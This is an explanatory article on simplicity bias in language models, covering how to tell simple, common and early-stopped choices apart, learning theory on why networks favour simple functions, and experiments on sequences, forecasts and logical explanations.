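# Simplicity bias in language models' choices of code, methods, designs and plans

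## What counts as choosing the simplest option

Simplicity bias is a tendency to choose the less complex of several options more often than the task justifies. In machine learning, the term also describes a learning system's tendency to learn simple functions first or preferentially. Critics accuse language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, of simplicity bias in the everyday sense. They say that a model asked for a program, a statistical method or a plan settles for a brute-force algorithm, a standard library, a routine regression or the first acceptable offer. Some of these choices may reflect a preference for simplicity. Others may reflect a preference for the most usual option, which need not be simple, or result from ending the work too soon.

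Suppose a chain of 200 shops wants to forecast next week's sales in each shop. The simplest method is to repeat last week's figure. The most common method in competition code is gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The best suited may be a hierarchical model, which estimates all the shops together so that data from the other shops informs the estimates for shops with little data. If a language model recommends boosted trees every time, its habit is not a simplicity bias, because repeating last week's figure is simpler.

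### How a language model arrives at a choice

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

The sum runs over all tokens u. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes how a decoding program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until it reaches a stop token or a length limit.

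Suppose that at temperature T = 1, a model's recommendation for the shops continues with "boosted trees" with probability 0.6, "last week's figure" with 0.3 and "a hierarchical model" with 0.1. (The numbers are invented, and they treat each name as one token.) At T = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As T approaches zero, the probability of "boosted trees" approaches 1, which is equivalent to greedy decoding, or always picking the most probable token. So a user who gets boosted trees a hundred times out of a hundred may be seeing a 60% preference combined with a temperature near zero. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that temperature changes how widely decoding explores the probabilities but doesn't change the learned probabilities themselves. No single setting is right for every purpose. *On Next-Token Prediction in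 LLMs* (2025) shows that random sampling suits the goal of imitating a distribution, while for goals such as getting a whole sequence exactly right, no efficient method is best in all cases.

Choosing greedily means taking the option that looks best now without exploring others or looking ahead. Greedy decoding is one example, but a model can make greedy choices about methods or plans at any temperature.

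*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) treats the target of training as the relative frequency of a passage among all passages of its length, so a high probability means "typical, not correct". This describes a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers, human or model ratings, and rewards, and it can change the probabilities considerably. One suspected influence at this stage is typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar-looking answers when correctness is equal. This bias may cause mode collapse, where a model's answers concentrate on one or a few options although many would be valid. A model's default is what it chooses when the request leaves the choice open.

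An agent is a language model that acts in several steps with tools, such as running code or searching. Its scaffold is the program around the model that supplies its prompts, memory, tools and search procedure. An agent working on the shop forecasts can open the sales file, fit a forecasting model, check the error and try again. The number of attempts depends partly on the scaffold, and any model limited to two attempts will appear to stop too early.

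### Simple, common or merely first

A common choice is the option that appears most often in training data or in current practice, whether or not it is simple. Early stopping means taking the first acceptable option, or ending work, before comparing alternatives. (Engineers also use the phrase for halting a training run, which is a separate matter.)

In forecasting, the simplest methods are clearly distinct from the common ones. In the M5 competition of 2020, 5,507 teams forecast Walmart's unit sales on Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science contests. The organisers' paper, *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020), names the naive forecast, which repeats the last value, and its seasonal variant as the simplest benchmarks for the task. It calls LightGBM, a program for boosted trees, the "standard method of choice" in Kaggle's recent forecasting contests.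 *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (2020) reports that in a contest on energy use, every winning solution used boosted trees, as did most of the analysis notebooks that other teams posted. Public notebooks are the sort of text that language models learn from.

Which methods count as common depends on the population, though. *Forecasting with trees* (Januschowski, Wang and colleagues, 2021) cites Kaggle's user surveys for 2019 and 2020, in which linear or logistic regression was the most popular technique and boosted trees ranked third. A model that always recommends regression may also be choosing it because it is common, but in a different population.

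Final answers alone rarely settle which behaviour is at work. A few comparisons would:

- Hold popularity fixed and vary complexity. Describe two invented forecasting methods that appear in no training text, one with two steps and one with nine, and give the longer one a clear advantage in accuracy at no extra cost. If the model keeps taking the short one, complexity is driving the choice.
- Find a case where the usual method is the more complex one. With the shops, a preference for boosted trees over last week's figure points to commonness.
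- Watch the process. Count the methods an agent tries before it commits, then make it try two more and see whether the answer changes. An agent that fits boosted trees, sees a tolerable error and quits has stopped early on a complex option.

A model that chooses by order or label can look as if it stopped at the first acceptable option. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that when the options were strictly equivalent, Claude-4.6 in English and Kimi-k2.5 in Chinese fell back on position or alphabetical order. In another of its tests, most models leaned towards whichever option was labelled C. A model that takes the first option on a list may have stopped comparing there, or it may just favour first place. Putting an unacceptable option first would distinguish between these explanations. Most models in the same study also chose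 the option with the highest displayed popularity count, so a preference for common options can come from the prompt as well as from training.

One model can have several of these leanings at once. *BiasScope* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, lists for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a "simplification bias" towards simpler explanations, even when a complex one is more accurate. It separately lists a "familiarity bias" towards answers that use familiar or advanced techniques, and a bias towards formal, sophisticated language. This model is very small by current standards, so the list is little evidence about the strongest models, but it does show that a single grader's preference for simpler answers can be distinct from its preference for familiar ones.

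### Measures of simplicity that disagree

The word "simple" can mean several things. The most general measure is description length, the number of bits needed to specify a pattern, program or hypothesis; mathematicians call its theoretical minimum Kolmogorov complexity. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) uses description length to explain which patterns neural networks learn first. Studies of actual choices tend to need something easier to count, such as lines of code, branches, parameters, running time, or the effort an option demands of the language model, meaning how much it has to write and how likely it is to make a mistake.

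Typical model sizes help compare the three forecasting methods on these measures. *Hierarchical Bayesian Regression for Multi-Location Sales Transaction Forecasting* (Agosta and Inchiosa, 2023) describes a hierarchical model for 49 fast-food shops. It summarises each shop's day in three coefficients and models each coefficient as an overall mean plus a weekday effect plus a shop effect. Each coefficient's model has 4 + 7 + 49 = 60 parameters and ran in under four minutes. The same design for 200 shops would have 211 parameters per coefficient. LightGBM's default settings allow 100 trees with up to 31 leaves each.

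| Rough measure, 200 shops | Last week's figure | Boosted trees | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code to write | one line | a few lines calling a library | a page, with checks on the fit |
| Branches in the fitted model | none | up to 3,000 | none |
| Fitted numbers | none | up to 3,100 leaf values, plus split points | 211 per coefficient |
| Running time | negligible | seconds | minutes |
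| Effort for the language model | least | little, given many published examples | most |

Using last week's figure is the simplest method by every measure in the table. Of the other two, boosted trees are simpler if an auditor counts lines of code but more complex if the auditor counts parameters.

Human experts disagree in the same way. In *Simple versus complex forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2015) call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand it, and they explicitly exclude the number of variables and the effort of building the model from this definition. They judge Bayesian methods, which include the hierarchical model, too complex for most people to understand. Makridakis and colleagues present the M5 results as showing the superiority of "simple ML methods", although the winner built 220 LightGBM models and averaged six of them for each series.

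Effort and frequency are also hard to separate. Boosted trees, for example, probably became common in part because they are easy to use. Januschowski and colleagues attribute the trees' popularity to their robustness. They point out that the default settings are good enough for a first attempt to be often competitive, and that one M5 entry with minimal data preparation came 59th.

### When a simple default is right

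Choosing the simple option is often correct. Green and Armstrong collected 97 comparisons of simple and complex forecasting methods from 32 papers. In the 25 papers with usable figures, complexity raised the error by 27% on average. Their review predates the M5 forecasting competition, whose winner had 22.4% less error than the best benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing (a running average that gives recent sales the most weight). The top 50 teams all beat that benchmark by more than 14%.

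The top 50, however, were under 1% of the field. Only 7.5% of teams beat exponential smoothing, and only 48.4% beat the naive forecast. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, grants that some teams may have lost interest after a first entry, but notes that exponential smoothing was more accurate than all five top entries on 19.3% of the series. The improvement also depended on what was being forecast. The top 50 improved forecasts of Walmart's total sales by an average of 40%, but forecasts of single products by only about 3%.

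A more accurate forecast can be worth nothing if it leads to the same decision. In Kolassa's example, a shop sells three units a week, has none in stock and can order only in packs of eight. A forecast of four is more accurate than a forecast of six, but the shop orders one pack either way. It would still have to pay for a complex forecasting system, keep it running and explain its errors to managers. In software engineering, *How Low Can You Go?* (2025) cites work on estimating project effort in which older text-mining methods predicted better than deep learning and ran over 100 times faster. It also cites experiments in which people asked to improve a design overlooked the option of taking something away, a habit that an assistant may correct by starting from the simple option.

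A simple default is sound when data are scarce, when a mistake does little harm, or when the people who inherit the work must be able to maintain it. It is less sound for a shop that runs frequent promotions. Most retailers rely on promotions, but Walmart runs few, as Kolassa points out, and this made exponential smoothing look better in M5 than it otherwise would have. In *Is there a Golden Rule?*, Fildes and Petropoulos (2014) object more generally to the preference for simple methods, arguing that no forecasting rule applies regardless of the data.

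### Bias as a choice that does not change

A default becomes a bias when a model keeps choosing it even though the requirements have changed. Detecting this takes more than one reply. Suppose using last week's figure is the best method for 30 of 100 differently worded briefs, but a model recommends it for 70. The 40 extra recommendations are what "more often than the task justifies" means.

In retail forecasting, the right choice of model depends on the requirements. In *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026) compared LightGBM with a "world model", a network that keeps a running state for each item and projects it forward under the planned prices and promotions. LightGBM was clearly more accurate on six of nine data sets for heavily promoted lines, fast sellers and lines with long histories. For existing items held out of training, LightGBM's forecasts were as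 low as two thirds of actual sales, while the world model's were within 11% of them. Averaging the two forecasts was the safe default for familiar lines and stores, with the lowest error in 22 of 27 cases.

Many of the 200 shops might have opened last month and have little sales history. *Effective Bayesian Modeling of Groups of Related Count Time Series* (2014) tested a severe case of this problem, with 24 related series, 20 of which had only four observations. Separate models could do little better than fit a constant, while a hierarchical model applied seasonal patterns from the four complete series to the short ones. *Bayesian Regression Approach for Building and Stacking Predictive Models* (2022) reports sound estimates of sales dynamics at the Rossmann chain from five days of history. The most basic hierarchical model estimates a shop's sales as a weighted average of the shop's own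 average and the average of all shops. The shop's own average gets weight n / (n + k), where n is the number of weeks of data and k is the week-to-week variance divided by the variance between shops. With k = 5, that weight is 50% for a shop with five weeks of sales and 95% for a shop with 95 weeks.

The hierarchical model's advantage shrinks with long histories. Agosta and Inchiosa, who had about 150 usable days, found only small gains over plain averages. For average demand by shop, for instance, the hierarchical model's error was 0.0381, against 0.0398 for plain averages, and it did worse on one of six measures. A language model that recommended the hierarchical model for every brief would be as biased as one that always recommended boosted trees. Bias can also favour complexity. Boosted trees are too complex for a kiosk with four weeks of sales, and the same test catches bloated code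 and needlessly elaborate explanations.

### The kinds of evidence

Theory explains why networks learn simple patterns first in training, but a network that does so could still recommend elaborate software. Controlled experiments test choice more directly, because the researcher sets the complexity of the options. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) paired one stretch of data with a simple and a complex continuation, and the large version of Chronos, a pretrained forecasting model, chose the simple one more consistently than smaller versions did. Preference data record what raters reward, which is mostly evidence about familiarity. Benchmarks compare model-written code with human code and can show when the model's code is too complex or too simple.

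Audits count which tools and designs models pick when nobody specifies one. The usual summary is Shannon entropy, which measures in bits how widely choices are spread and is zero when the choice is always the same. Low entropy shows that a model has a narrow default, but not whether its favourite is simple or just common. Records of agents at work are the best evidence of early stopping because they preserve the order of attempts. Simulations of planning and decisions can measure how much worse a greedy choice is, since the designer knows the better plan. Trials of remedies can also help identify causes. If an instruction to compare three methods changes what a model picks, stopping early was part of the problem.

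## Theory of why trained networks favour simple patterns

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using numbers called weights, which start out random and change during training. Networks tend to compute simple functions even while the weights are still random. A result about probability, which applies to many systems besides neural networks, helps explain why.

### Random inputs and compressible outputs

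Suppose coin tosses supply the bits of a computer program. The chance of tossing a particular program of l bits is 2^−l, so an output that a short program can print turns up far more often than one that needs a long program. In the 1970s, Leonid Levin proved the coding theorem, which bounds the probability of an output x between 2^−K(x) and a constant multiple of 2^−K(x). Here K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x.

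The theorem covers idealised computers that can run any program, and no general method can calculate K(x). Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker version for ordinary maps from inputs to outputs:

P(x) ≲ 2^(−a·K̃(x) − b)

P(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen input produces the output x, and ≲ means "at most, approximately". K̃(x) is an estimate of the complexity of x, based on how many distinct patterns a compression algorithm finds in it. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on x. A first estimate of a is log₂ of the number of possible outputs, divided by the largest K̃ among them, and b is zero by default.

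One test of the bound used RNA, a chain molecule that folds into shapes. The inputs were random sequences of 55 units, and the outputs were their folded shapes. With a = 0.32, the bound on a shape's probability falls by a factor of about nine for every ten extra bits of complexity. Half of all sequences fold into fewer than 0.1% of the shapes. The bound also worked for a model of the body's daily clock and for a financial trading model.

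Not every map from inputs to outputs favours simple outputs. A 32 × 32 matrix of random plus and minus ones produces some outputs much more often than others, but the frequent ones are no simpler than the rest. The derivation of simplicity bias requires a map with a short description, which a random matrix lacks.

The bound also sets only an upper limit on an output's probability, so a simple output can be rare. According to a follow-up paper, *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, outputs with probabilities far below the limit come from unusually simple inputs. Since most inputs are complex, these outputs can't have much probability in total.

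A neural network can be treated as a map from its weights to the function it computes. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studied small networks that read seven bits and answer yes or no. Seven bits allow 128 inputs and therefore 2^128 functions. When the weights were drawn at random, the probability of getting a given function fell roughly as 2^−K, where K measures the function's complexity. The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. Starting from a wider spread of random weights weakened the bias towards simple functions, and networks with the weaker bias did much worse when the target function was simple. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

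Training in this system largely preserved the bias of the random weights. It found functions with nearly the same probabilities as drawing weights at random and keeping those that fit the data. The bias may not require neurons, since *Why AI works* (Fink, 2026) derives an exponential bias towards simple functions from repeatedly applying logical rules in a fully connected system.

### Few simple outputs, many complex ones

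A model can favour each simple output over each complex one and still produce mostly complex outputs, because complex outputs are far more numerous. Of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, two are constant (all zeros or all ones) and 184,756 are balanced (exactly ten ones). If each constant string is 1,000 times more likely than each balanced one, the output is still about 92 times more likely to be balanced than constant (184,756 / 2,000 ≈ 92). A few balanced strings, such as 0101 repeated, are also simple, but most have no short description.

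The forum post *A brief note on simplicity bias* uses binary strings to argue that informal talk about neural networks should distinguish a "pointwise" bias, which compares one simple function with one complex function, from claims about how complex the resulting function will be. Dingle and colleagues give the same warning about their own bound.

How much the objection matters depends on the strength of the bias. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^−K, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely. Mingard and colleagues found nearly this pattern in their strongly biased network. In the weakened one, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times likelier than the average function, but with about 3 × 10^38 functions in total, complex ones dominated. Training couldn't overcome this.

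### When a learner drops a shortcut

Training data can justify a more complex rule. The minimum description length principle makes the trade-off explicit with a two-part code, which first describes a rule and then supplies whatever information the rule's predictions leave out. Marty and colleagues model a neural network as a learner that picks the rule with the lowest expected total:

total bits = L + N · H

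L is the description length of the rule, N is the number of training examples, and H is the average number of bits needed to specify the right answer given the rule's prediction. For a yes-or-no question and a rule with error rate e, H is the binary entropy, −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

For example, a shortcut might take 20 bits to describe and err on 10% of cases, while a full rule takes 200 bits and errs on 1%. The entropy of the errors is then 0.469 bits per case for the shortcut and 0.081 for the full rule.

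| Training examples | Shortcut, total bits | Full rule, total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.9 | 208.1 |
| 464 | 237.6 | 237.5 |
| 1,000 | 489.0 | 280.8 |

The learner switches from the shortcut to the full rule after (200 − 20) / (0.469 − 0.081), or about 464 examples. If the shortcut is wrong on 20% of cases, the switch comes after about 281 examples. Repeating the training examples that the shortcut gets wrong should have a similar effect. If the full rule takes 400 bits to describe instead of 200, the switch comes after about 979 examples.

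Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to decide whether the handwritten digit in an image was below or above five. The digit's shape determined the answer. Its colour often matched the answer and was easier to learn. A watermark in the last column of pixels was highly predictive, but using it required memorising a set of arbitrary patterns. As the amount of data increased, networks moved from colour to shape in one set-up and from shape to watermark in another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the theory predicts abrupt switches and the real networks changed gradually.

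More data corrected one fault but led the learner to rely on watermarks, which could stop predicting the digit when the images came from a new source. With less data, the learner would have kept using the digit's shape, which is the reliable clue.

The correlation is impressive, but the theory relies on estimates of L from training experiments. For each clue, the researchers trained networks on data in which only that clue was informative and measured how quickly they learned it. The theory therefore predicts which clue a network will favour from how fast networks learn each one alone, without explaining why shape takes longer to learn than colour.

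### Next-token training as compression

Language models learn by predicting the next token. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025) show in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* that this objective matches a compression method called prequential coding, even though the objective doesn't explicitly reward short descriptions.

Imagine a sender and a receiver who have the same learning algorithm. The sender encodes the first item with an untrained model. Both then train on that item, and the sender encodes the second item with the improved model, which takes −log₂ p bits if the model gave that item probability p. They continue in this way to the end of the data. The total is

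L_preq = Σ −log₂ p_i(d_{i+1})

where p_i is the model after i items and d_{i+1} is the next item. The sender never has to transmit the model, because the receiver can rebuild it from the items already received.

A very basic learner shows the effect. It gives each possible value of the next bit a probability of (times that value has appeared + 1) / (bits so far + 2). Encoding eight ones in a row with these probabilities takes 3.2 bits, while encoding eight bits with four ones takes 9.3. Without a model, either string would take 8. A pattern takes fewer bits to encode if the learner picks it up quickly.

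The loss in next-token training, added up over a sequence, is the same sum. While a language model processes a prompt, its fixed weights act as the learner, and its activations hold the model learned so far. Training on many sequences therefore favours weights that pick up a new pattern from few examples, and Elmoznino and colleagues argue that such a learner implicitly fits simple models. They also found that current methods can underfit, producing a model too simple for the data, and can fail on unfamiliar kinds of task.

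The loss is exactly equivalent to the code length, but a short code only loosely implies a simple model. "Simple" here means quick for this particular network to learn, and earlier training changes what it can learn quickly. Marty and colleagues point out that a pretrained network has already absorbed much structure, so it may need few additional bits to encode a complex rule.

### Weighing hypotheses within a prompt

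Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, tested whether transformers, the type of network behind current language models, prefer simple explanations of the examples in a prompt. They used Markov chains, random sequences in which the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of preceding symbols, which is one in an order-1 chain and three in an order-3 chain. Any order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the earlier two symbols have no effect, so order-1 data can never rule out the more complex order-3 explanation.

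An ideal Bayesian predictor averages over the possible orders s:

p(next = v | X) = Σ_s p(s | X) · p(v | X, s)

p(s | X) = p(X | s) π(s) / Σ_r p(X | r) π(r)

X is the prompt, v is a candidate for the next symbol, and π(s) is the prior probability of order s; the sum in the second line runs over all orders r. For a long prompt of T symbols from an alphabet of V,

log p(X | s) ≈ fit − [V^s (V − 1) / 2] · log T

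The fit term is the log-likelihood of the prompt under the best chain of order s, and the rest is a penalty for complexity. With an alphabet of three symbols and a prompt of 300 symbols, the penalty is about 17 for order 1 and 154 for order 3 (in natural logarithms), so the order-3 hypothesis has to improve the fit by 137 to match the order-1 score. If the sequence really has order 3, the improvement grows in proportion to T while the penalty grows only with log T, so the order-3 hypothesis eventually scores higher, much as the full rule overtakes the shortcut.

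Deora and colleagues trained a transformer on an equal mix of order-1 and order-3 Markov chains and tested it on new ones. Its predictions matched the frequencies of pairs of symbols on order-1 prompts and of groups of four symbols on order-3 prompts.

A second experiment used linear regression with 10 or 20 input variables. In the simple version of the task, half of the variables had no effect. When a prompt had at least half as many examples as variables, but fewer examples than variables, the simple and complex solutions both fitted the examples perfectly. The transformer's predictions were much closer to those of the simple solution.

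They also tested GPT-4 on strings of five to seven bits. When the examples in the prompt fitted both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three other bits", GPT-4 followed the first-bit rule. When only the majority rule fitted, its answers agreed more with the majority rule. The evidence is modest because the test used 50 prompts per condition and a single pair of rules, and GPT-4 may have copied the first bit because it is the most conspicuous, rather than because the rule is simpler.

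The preference for simple chains disappeared when the training sequences were all complex. Transformers trained only on order-3 chains still used order-3 statistics when the prompt came from an order-1 chain. So in these experiments, the architecture alone didn't produce the preference, and the training data had to include simple chains.

The formula also has separate terms for simplicity and frequency. The penalty term depends on complexity, while π(s) depends on how often each kind of sequence occurs. The two orders were equally frequent in the experiment, but simple and complex patterns aren't equally frequent in ordinary text. A language model trained on ordinary text could therefore favour a complex hypothesis just because sequences of that kind are common in its training data.

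### What attention makes easy

Transformers combine information from different positions in a text through attention, which takes weighted averages over the tokens. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes why attention with random weights comes close to a plain average. The scores that determine how much each token counts are all near zero, so every token counts about equally. Averaging reinforces what the tokens have in common and reduces the effect of their differences. Changing one token in a long text therefore makes little difference, which may be part of the reason for the transformer's best-documented bias, a tendency towards functions with low sensitivity.

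A function's sensitivity on a string of bits is the number of single-bit changes that would alter the output. Bhattamishra et al. (2023) found a stronger bias towards low-sensitivity functions in random transformers than in recurrent networks, an older design. In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) used sensitivity to small random changes in the input to distinguish transformers from other networks on several kinds of data.

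Low sensitivity and a short description are different properties. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) compared three rules that can each be stated in one line.

| Rule for a string of N bits | Single-bit changes that alter the answer | Learnable for long inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY: is the number of ones even? | all N, on every string | no |
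| FIRST: copy the first bit | one, on every string | no |
| MAJORITY: are there more ones than zeros? | none, on most strings | yes, they conjecture |

Kövér and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function with many strings of low sensitivity. In PARITY and FIRST, every string has at least one bit that changes the answer when flipped, so random weights have essentially no chance of computing either function for long inputs. They conclude that transformers cannot learn PARITY or FIRST. Trained transformers did learn MAJORITY reliably.

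GPT-4 evidently had no trouble copying the first bit of a short string. The proof concerns inputs that grow without limit, so it is a poor guide to ordinary prompts. It also assumes that a small stabilising constant in the network is zero. The same paper proves that when this constant is above zero, as it is in most working models, a transformer can recognise only constant functions for arbitrarily long inputs.

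Another measure ranks PARITY differently. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) counts how many attention heads, the units that each compute one weighted average, a single layer needs to represent a function. Almost every function of n bits needs a number of heads that grows nearly as fast as 2^n, but PARITY needs far fewer. A transformer can therefore have ample capacity to represent a short rule and still fail to learn it.

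Simplicity bias can be a handicap when data are noisy. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work in which researchers used transformers' "extreme simplicity bias" to build noisy data sets that the models fail to learn. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026), a paper on how well one architecture's biases suit different tasks, summarises a possible cause of the bias: highly sensitive functions correspond to sharp solutions, where a slight change to the weights ruins the result, and training has difficulty finding them.

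The training method also affects simplicity bias. Under ordinary gradient descent, simplified networks show a step-by-step form of this bias. They learn one component of the data at a time, and simplified attention layers develop one head while the others stay near zero. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that a simplified form of Muon, a newer method of updating the weights, removes both patterns.

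### From learned patterns to proposed algorithms

These results describe the function that a network learns, whereas an algorithm that a language model proposes is part of that function's output. A simple function can therefore produce a complex recommendation. For example, a language model that answered every forecasting request with the M5 winner's 220 boosted-tree models would be computing a constant function, the simplest kind, but recommending a very elaborate method.

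If the findings on sensitivity carry over to advice, they predict that a model's recommendation will stay the same when a detail of the brief changes. That would count as a bias because the choice doesn't respond to the requirements, but the recommended method could be simple or complex. The sensitivity studies didn't test advice, and bit strings are very different from forecasting briefs.

Compression doesn't show that a method is simple either, because a trained model's shortest codes go to the outputs it assigns the highest probability. With the invented probabilities for the 200 shops (0.6 for boosted trees, 0.3 for last week's figure and 0.1 for a hierarchical model), encoding the recommendations takes 0.74, 1.74 and 3.32 bits respectively. Boosted trees get the shortest code, although repeating last week's figure is by far the simpler method.

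The two-part code suggests looking for simplicity bias on subjects with little training text. On subjects with plenty of text, a model has enough examples to justify a complex rule about which method suits which problem. On rare subjects it may never see enough examples to reach the crossover, so a crude rule such as "forecasting means boosted trees" may persist. Here too, the rule for choosing is crude, but the method it picks can be complicated.

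The theory may also apply less well to large language models, because most of the experiments used small networks and artificial tasks. Mingard and colleagues expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from other biases that the training method introduces. Post-training then changes the probabilities again, so researchers need to test a model's choices to find out which options it favours, as they did by having GPT-3 continue number sequences.

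## Experiments on sequences, explanations and designs

### Number sequences

Number sequences suit this kind of test because their complexity is easy to measure. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, generated sequences from short arithmetic expressions. Each expression combined the number 2 and the position i, counted from zero, using addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for an expression that produces it. A computer can find this restricted form of description length by listing all the small expressions.

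They then measured the probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to each sequence. The average probability fell exponentially as complexity rose, whereas a model with no bias toward simplicity would have assigned the same average probability at every level of complexity. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, assigned higher probability to simple sequences than the much smaller versions did.

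GPT-3 may have favoured these sequences because runs such as 0, 1, 2, 3 are common in text. To separate this explanation from a preference for simplicity itself, Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-2 with random weights, before any training. They used strings of ten symbols made by repeating a shorter block, so that ten zeros have complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. The untrained network still produced the simpler strings exponentially more often, so part of the preference exists before training, as the theory of random weights predicts. The preference was even stronger in versions of GPT-2 trained on text. However, the untrained network was tested only on repetition, so the result is not evidence that such a network would favour 0, 3, 8, 15 over a sequence with a longer formula.

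A tendency to repeat is a nuisance in prose but helps with forecasting, because sales and temperatures often follow weekly or yearly cycles. A model that tends to repeat itself will continue 4.2, 8.6, 1.0, 4.2, 8.6 with 1.0, which requires no arithmetic. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, wrote each series as a string of digits, had a language model continue the string about 20 times, and took the median at each step. With GPT-3 or LLaMA-2 70B, this method had the lowest or second-lowest average error on every benchmark collection they tried, without any training on the series.

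Gruver and colleagues also checked how GPT-3 traded simplicity against accuracy. They generated noisy data from the formula x + cos(x), a rising line with a wave on it, and used a search program to find formulas of different lengths that fitted the first 70% of the points. GPT-3 rated as most likely the formulas that balanced a good fit against a small number of symbols. A very short formula would have missed the wave, so the extra symbols were worth having. GPT-3's preference was close to what the task justified, so it isn't a simplicity bias in the critics' sense.

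GPT-3 had more trouble with series that combined several patterns, continuing them correctly only some of the time. GPT-4 continued them correctly more consistently. Gruver and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from the limited computation a model can do per token. If so, a model may leave one of two patterns out of a forecast, making it too simple, without having any preference for simple forecasts.

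### A simple and a complex future

The test of the forecasting model Chronos in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* is more direct, because it puts two continuations side by side. Chronos turns the values of a series into tokens and predicts them with a language-model architecture. The past was either a straight line or a single wave. The simple future continued it, while the complex future added extra waves. The difference in complexity was the number of bits needed to specify those waves:

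ΔK = Σ (bits for frequency + bits for amplitude + bits for phase)

The sum is over the added waves. As an invented example, if each of two added waves takes 4 bits for its frequency, 3 for its amplitude and 3 for its phase, ΔK is 20 bits. The model's win rate is the share of pairs in which it gives the simple future a higher probability than the complex one, with ties counting as half.

When ΔK is zero, the two futures are identical and every version of Chronos scores about 0.5. When ΔK is very large, the complex future differs so clearly from the past that every version's score approaches 1. Between these extremes, the large version prefers the simple future more strongly, which matches the pattern for GPT-3.

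The comparison between sizes is fair because the data were constructed the same way for all of them. The shape of the curve is less informative because, as ΔK grew, the researchers also reduced the noise and removed hints of the extra waves from the past, partly to stop the win rates from reaching 1 too early. The simple future was also usually the right answer, because the past gave little reason to expect more waves. To find a bias, researchers would need to put the extra waves clearly into the past and count how often the model left them out of the future.

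### The simplest explanation of a set of facts

Explaining observations is harder than comparing two futures, because the model has to come up with the options itself. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested this with logic puzzles. Occam's razor is the principle that simpler theories are better, other things being equal. A program produces each puzzle in four steps:

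1. It builds a tree of categories, such as ragdolls under cats and cats under felines, and gives the categories properties and named members.
2. It hides some of the facts, which become the answers to the puzzle.
3. For each hidden fact, it generates about three observations that the fact would explain.
4. It writes the remaining facts and the observations in English, using invented category names such as "wumpus" so that knowledge of real animals is no help.

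A hidden fact can be a property ("all cats are cute"), a membership ("Amy is a cat") or a link between categories ("all cats are felines"). The model has to propose hypotheses that together explain every observation. Sun and Saparov score how economical the hypotheses are with a ratio:

q = (average uses per proposed hypothesis) / (average uses per hidden fact)

A "use" is one appearance in the step-by-step proofs of the observations. The score is 0 if the hypotheses leave any observation unexplained, and the hidden facts themselves score 1.

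Sun and Saparov illustrate the score with an example about real animals, in which the hidden facts are that Fae is a tiger, all mammals are hairy and all rodents are mammals. One answer gets the first two right but splits the third into separate claims about rats and squirrels and adds a needless claim about cats.

| Answer | Hypotheses, with number of uses | Average uses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
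| Hidden facts | Fae is a tiger (3), all mammals are hairy (3), all rodents are mammals (3) | 3 | 1 |
| Longer answer | Fae is a tiger (3), all mammals are hairy (3), all rats are mammals (2), all squirrels are mammals (1), all cats are hairy (1) | 2 | 0.67 |
| Every observation restated as a hypothesis | one use each | 1 | 0.33 |

The last row is an extra case worked out from the same formula. All three answers explain the observations, so a test that checked only for a valid explanation would accept all of them.

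On the easiest puzzles, with one hidden fact and a tree of height one, models generally found the simplest explanation more than 80% of the time. Their accuracy fell as the trees grew. With several hidden facts, accuracy dropped from above 80% at height one to below 50% at height two for every model in the main comparison except GPT-4o, although the average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. At height four, all of these models explained the observations in at least 20% of puzzles, but rarely with the simplest set of hypotheses.

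Sun and Saparov also tested GPT-5.4 and o3, two models trained to reason at length before answering. Both did better than Llama 3 70B, an older model. On small trees, nearly all of their explanations were often valid, but notably fewer were the simplest. As the trees grew, the share of simplest explanations fell faster than the share of valid ones.

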